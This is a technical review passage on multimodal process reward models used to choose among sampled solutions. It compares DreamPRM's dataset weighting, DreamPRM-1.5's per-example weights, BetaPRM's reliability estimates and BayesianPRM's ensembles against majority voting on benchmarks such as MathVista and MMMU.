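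The advantage of generative verifiers and the transfer from mathematics to code depend more on text. A verifier can find a mistake in a program or calculation by rechecking it, but rechecking doesn't correct a misread figure. Successful transfer from mathematics to code is therefore weak evidence of transfer from geometry to charts, where the verifier also has to read axes, colours and legends.

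## What makes a verifier transfer better?

Some researchers change how much each example counts when training a multimodal PRM, while others have the PRM estimate how reliable its own scores are. In their developers' tests, these methods usually beat an ordinary PRM by one to three points. When another group tested two of the methods, the advantage was smaller, and it almost disappeared with one policy model.

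### Weighting the training datasets

Training on a wider range of subjects helped text-only verifiers, but multimodal datasets differ a lot in how much a verifier can learn from them. AI2D, a set of school science diagrams, includes a question about the order of a flea's life stages that a model can answer without the picture. M3CoT's questions need several steps of reasoning. DreamPRM, the 2-billion-parameter verifier by Cao and colleagues, learns a separate weight for each dataset.

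Its training data comes from 15 public datasets on science, charts, geometry and everyday knowledge, with about 1,000 examples from each. Another 1,000 or so questions from MMMU, the university-level benchmark, serve only to set the weights. Training alternates between two loops.

The *inner loop* adjusts the PRM's parameters, φ. The PRM predicts the Monte Carlo estimate mcᵢ for each step, and the squared errors on dataset k count in proportion to its weight αₖ:

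inner loss = Σₖ αₖ Lₖ(φ), where Lₖ(φ) is the sum of (pᵢ − mcᵢ)² over the steps in dataset k

The *outer loop* adjusts the weights. The PRM scores solutions to the MMMU questions, and the program combines the step scores by summing their log-odds, as it will at test time. The function s(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1. The program compares that number with r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

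outer loss = sum of [s(Σᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ))) − r]² over the MMMU solutions

The outer loop therefore needs only final answers for the MMMU questions, not step labels.

An example with one parameter, φ, shows how an update works. Suppose φ starts at 0, and the losses are (φ − 1)² on dataset A, (φ + 0.5)² on dataset B and (φ − 0.8)² on MMMU. The best φ for MMMU is 0.8, which is much closer to A's best value (1) than to B's (−0.5). The weights on A and B both start at 1, and the step sizes are 0.1 for the inner loop and 0.5 for the outer loop.

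1. At φ = 0, the slope of the loss is −2 for A and +1 for B. The weighted sum is −1, so the inner loop moves φ to 0.1.
2. At φ = 0.1, the slope of the MMMU loss is 2 × (0.1 − 0.8) = −1.4, so a higher φ would reduce the loss.
3. An extra unit of weight on A would have moved φ up by 0.2, and an extra unit on B would have moved it down by 0.1. The MMMU loss therefore changes by −1.4 × 0.2 = −0.28 per unit of weight on A and by −1.4 × −0.1 = +0.14 per unit on B.
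4. The outer loop raises A's weight to 1 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 1.14 and lowers B's to 1 − 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.93.
5. The next inner step moves φ to 0.194. With equal weights, it would have reached only 0.160.

A dataset's weight rises when training on it also reduces error on MMMU. During training, all weights started at 1 and ended between 0.55 (AI2D) and 1.49 (M3CoT). Cao and colleagues conclude that the weights reflect dataset quality. But FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about computer-generated charts, also ended near 1.5, so it seems safer to read a weight as measuring how useful a dataset is for MMMU.

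### Results with eight solutions

Cao and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among eight solutions from InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO on five benchmarks. MM-Vet and MMStar cover general visual questions, and the other three cover mathematics.

| Method | WeMath | MathVista | MathVision | MM-Vet | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 51.7 | 65.4 | 20.4 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 50.5 |
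| Self-consistency | 56.4 | 67.1 | 20.7 | 57.4 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| Outcome verifier | 56.9 | 65.3 | 20.5 | 55.9 | 60.1 | 51.7 |
| Unweighted PRM | 54.2 | 67.2 | 20.6 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 52.3 |
| PRM, data chosen by clustering and ranking | 54.7 | 67.5 | 21.0 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 53.0 |
| PRM, data chosen by difficulty, quality and diversity | 57.1 | 65.8 | 20.2 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 52.7 |
| DreamPRM | 57.4 | 68.9 | 22.1 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 54.4 |

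On average, the unweighted PRM did no better than self-consistency, and on WeMath it was 2.2 points worse. DreamPRM beat self-consistency on all five benchmarks, by 2.2 points on average. Its largest lead was 4.0 points on MM-Vet, where answers are free text and majority voting is less effective.

Leads on single benchmarks are less reliable. In a later paper, Cao and Xie list eight runs of the same policy model, each with one solution per question, and its WeMath score ranges from 50.2 to 53.7. A one-point lead on WeMath could therefore be chance.

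DreamPRM's prompt mattered about as much as its weight learning. Removing the instruction to reason in five fixed steps lowered its average score by 2.5 points, and removing the weight learning lowered it by 2.3. Anyone who uses DreamPRM with a different prompt may therefore lose much of its benefit.

### Does tuning on MMMU count as transfer?

DreamPRM's gains arguably count as transfer. None of the five test benchmarks is MMMU, and the MMMU questions influence the PRM only through 15 weights. MMMU also covers 30 subjects and 30 types of image, so weights that suit it are unlikely to suit only one kind of problem.

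But a broad tuning set also makes the test easier, because it probably includes material similar to the test questions. Tuning the weights on some subjects and image types and testing on others would be a stricter test.

Even a few weights can fit a particular set of questions. Cao and Xie tuned 20 dataset weights on one half of MMMU's validation set and scored 80.9 on the other half. Tuning on the test half itself raised the score to 84.8. If the split was random, overfitting explains this gap better than a difference between the tuning and test distributions, which is the main cause Cao and Xie give for such gaps. Two random halves of one benchmark should have the same distribution.

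An independent test found a smaller benefit. Qiao and colleagues applied DreamPRM's method to VisualPRM400K and used the resulting verifier to choose among 16 solutions. It beat an ordinary PRM by 0.6 points with InternVL3-8B as the policy model and by 0.1 points with Qwen3-VL-8B. VisualPRM400K may contain fewer poor examples than the 15 datasets in the original experiment, which would leave less for the weights to correct.

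### Weighting single examples

In DreamPRM-1.5, Cao and Xie give each training example its own weight, because a single dataset can contain both trivial and demanding questions. They tested two versions, both with weights between 0 and 2:

- *Instance Table* stores a separate weight for each of about 10,000 examples.
- *Instance Net* uses a small network with 41 parameters to calculate a weight from the PRM's internal representation of an example. The network stays the same size however many examples there are, so Cao and Xie trained this version on 100,000.

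The outer loop uses about 1,200 questions from MMMU-Pro, with four GPT-5-mini solutions to each. It averages the step scores instead of summing their log-odds.

The weights in Instance Table spread out between 0 and 2 and settled after about 60% of training. In Instance Net, they started high and fell towards 0, which Cao and Xie compare to a schedule for the loss. Instance Net may therefore help partly by making the model learn less as training goes on, rather than by distinguishing good examples from bad ones.

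With GPT-5-mini as the policy model, Instance Table beat DreamPRM by 3.4 points on MMMU, but that advantage doesn't appear elsewhere. Both papers report results for InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO on WeMath, MathVista, MathVision and MMStar, and their single-solution scores are identical. DreamPRM averages 52.7 on these four benchmarks, Instance Net 52.5 and Instance Table 52.4.

The comparison is imperfect because DreamPRM-1.5 has only 1 billion parameters and its training examples come from VisualPRM400K, but the pattern suggests that much of the extra gain on MMMU came from tuning on similar questions with solutions from the same policy model.

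### A PRM that predicts its own reliability

An ordinary PRM may give two steps the same score of 0.8 even if one score is much better supported than the other. BetaPRM, from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, outputs two numbers for each step. The mean μ is the predicted chance of reaching the right answer, and the concentration κ is the confidence in that prediction. Together they define a Beta distribution over possible success rates from 0 to 1, which is narrow when κ is high and wide when κ is low.

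BetaPRM learns from the number of successful continuations, K out of N = 16, instead of treating K/N as the exact success rate. Its loss is −ln P(K), where B is the beta function and

P(K) = [N! ÷ (K!(N − K)!)] × B(K + μκ, N − K + (1 − μ)κ) ÷ B(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

For example, with μ = 0.8, a cautious and a nearly certain prediction give these probabilities:

| Confidence | P(13 of 16 succeed) | P(8 of 16 succeed) |
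|---|---|---|
| Low (κ = 4) | 10.4% | 3.4% |
| Near certainty (very high κ) | 24.6% | 0.6% |

The loss rewards high confidence (κ) when the prediction (μ) is close to K/N and penalises it heavily when the prediction is wrong. A second term in the loss increases the penalty for high κ when μ differs from K/N.

The uncertainty of a step is the standard deviation of its curve:

u = √[μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1)]

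When μ is 0.8, u is 0.18 if κ is 4 and 0.04 if κ is 99. The program ranks solutions by their average μ minus a penalty proportional to the share of steps whose u exceeds a cut-off.

The BetaPRM paper trains verifiers from four base models and uses each to choose among 16 solutions from InternVL2.5-8B. On four mathematics benchmarks, BetaPRM beat a standard PRM by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model. The paper doesn't report results for majority voting. It also selects BetaPRM's penalty and cut-off from 15 combinations, whereas the standard PRM had no such settings. If that selection used the test benchmarks, it favoured BetaPRM.

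BetaPRM was no better at finding errors. On VisualProcessBench, its difference from the standard PRM ranged from −0.6 to +1.2 points.

### Combining 20 predictions for each step

BayesianPRM (Qiao et al., October 2026) addresses two sources of error. The PRM may mispredict how often the model that produced its training labels would succeed, and the current policy model may succeed more or less often than that model.

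They found that a PRM trained without the Geometry3K dataset made substantially larger errors on it than on held-out examples from a familiar source, even though its training data included other geometry datasets. When the much weaker InternVL2.5-2B wrote the continuations, the PRM tended to overestimate that model's chances of success, especially on MathVision, which was also outside the training data.

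BayesianPRM makes 20 predictions for each step, using 20 small output networks on one shared model. It combines them in two stages:

1. Another network, trained on held-out examples, estimates how reliable each prediction is for the current step and gives it a weight wₘ.
2. The program multiplies each weight by e^(−rₘ/0.05), where rₘ is the predicted success rate, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This favours the lower predictions.

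Suppose a step has just three predictions, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, their weighted average is 0.81, but the second stage lowers the score to 0.61. If they are 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78, the average is again 0.81, and the final score is 0.80. The second stage therefore lowers a step's score much more when the predictions disagree.

BayesianPRM scored 62.23 on VisualProcessBench, 2.44 points above a standard PRM (59.79), but part of this lead may depend on the cut-off score above which a step counts as correct. Qiao and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.8 for every verifier. The BetaPRM researchers chose the best cut-off for each verifier, and their standard PRM, also built on InternVL3-8B, scored 60.69.

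Qiao and colleagues also compared how well four verifiers, all trained on VisualPRM400K, choose among 16 solutions. The table gives averages for MathVision, the vision-only version of MathVerse, MathVista and MMStar.

| Method | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 51.8 | 49.4 |
| Majority vote | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Standard PRM | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| DreamPRM | 55.6 | 52.3 |
| BetaPRM | 55.7 | 52.4 |
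| BayesianPRM | 56.5 | 53.1 |

BayesianPRM beat voting by 2.2 points with InternVL3-8B and by 0.9 with Qwen3-VL-8B. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the other three verifiers barely beat voting. That model scores only 20.1 on MathVision with a single solution, compared with 29.9 for the older InternVL3-8B, so truncated solutions or unreadable answers may have affected the Qwen results.

Qiao and colleagues based their version of BetaPRM on the published code, but found a smaller lead over the standard PRM than BetaPRM's developers did. Its predicted success rates were also less accurate than the standard PRM's. The mean squared error on the four benchmarks was 0.225 for BetaPRM, 0.209 for the standard PRM and 0.173 for BayesianPRM.

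### When to fall back on voting

Voting sometimes did better than the verifiers in these experiments. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it beat all four verifiers on MathVision. With InternVL3-8B, it beat every verifier except BayesianPRM on MMStar. Choosing the better of voting and the standard PRM on each benchmark would have raised the standard PRM's average by a little under half a point with either policy model, but that choice would require labelled questions.

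A verifier's uncertainty could make this decision separately for each question, but only if it shows when the verifier is less accurate than the vote. Suppose the two choose different answers to 100 questions, with the verifier right on 30, the vote on 25 and neither on the rest. If the verifier is unsure about 40 of these questions, the benefit depends on which ones they are:

| | Verifier right when sure (60 questions) | Vote right when verifier is unsure (40 questions) | Total with fallback |
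|---|---|---|---|
| Informative uncertainty | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Uninformative uncertainty | 18 | 10 | 28 |

If a verifier's uncertainty is uninformative, falling back on voting when it is uncertain works worse than always trusting the verifier. The score gap that Baxevanakis and Yang measured on exam questions was uninformative because it was almost the same for good and bad changes. Voting may also do badly on the questions that make a verifier uncertain.

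Neither the BetaPRM nor the BayesianPRM paper tests a fallback on voting. The BetaPRM researchers instead use uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling:

1. The policy model writes four solutions, and BetaPRM scores them.
2. The program stops if the best solution's score minus 0.3 times its average uncertainty is higher than every other solution's score plus 0.3 times its own.
3. Otherwise, the program takes the strongest rival, cuts it off at a weak or uncertain step and has the policy model write four new continuations.
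4. This repeats until one solution is clearly ahead or there are 16 in total.

If the best solution scores 0.80 and a rival scores 0.72, both with an uncertainty of 0.10, the program stops because the best solution's lower value (0.77) is above the rival's upper value (0.75). If the rival scores 0.76, its upper value is 0.79 and the search continues.

Compared with always writing 16 solutions, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points across four benchmarks and two verifiers. Without the stopping rule, accuracy never rose and usually fell, probably because later solutions gave the verifier more chances to overrate a wrong answer.

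The same test could trigger a fallback to voting when no solution is clearly ahead, but it would need to compare the best solutions for different answers. It currently compares solutions even when they have the same final answer, so the program can keep sampling when they already agree.

Low uncertainty from BayesianPRM doesn't rule out a misread image, because its 20 predictions all depend on one model's interpretation of that image. A separate check of visual claims, such as the one by Wang, Guan and colleagues, is better suited to catching these errors.

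### Adapting with few labels

DreamPRM-1.5 comes closest to testing adaptation with few labels. In the experiment with separate halves of MMMU's validation set, Cao and Xie tuned the weights on only about 450 questions with known answers. But the PRM still needed 10,000 training examples with step labels, and they compared configurations on the same half they used for testing, which probably made their best score (83.8) somewhat too high.

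Qiao and colleagues tested adaptation to a new policy model, but with far more data. They took a fifth of VisualPRM400K, roughly 110,000 solutions, and relabelled the steps using continuations from InternVL3-8B. They used these labels to correct a standard PRM's scores in three ways, one of which adjusted how extreme the scores were. The corrected scores predicted success on the four test benchmarks less accurately than those of an uncorrected PRM. A correction fitted to familiar problems may therefore fail on new ones, although the uncorrected PRM had also trained on more data.

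The new labels reduced BayesianPRM's mean squared error in predicting success from 0.173 to 0.123, but its accuracy at choosing among 16 solutions rose only from 56.5% to 56.75%. More accurate predictions don't improve selection much if they leave the solutions ranked in nearly the same order.

*FUSE* (2026) proposes combining several verifiers without any labelled data, which would suit a new subject with no marked answers. Its pool includes general reward models and a Qwen PRM, whose average, minimum and maximum step scores count as three separate verifiers. The models in the pool appear to be mainly text models, so the approach would still need testing on questions with images.
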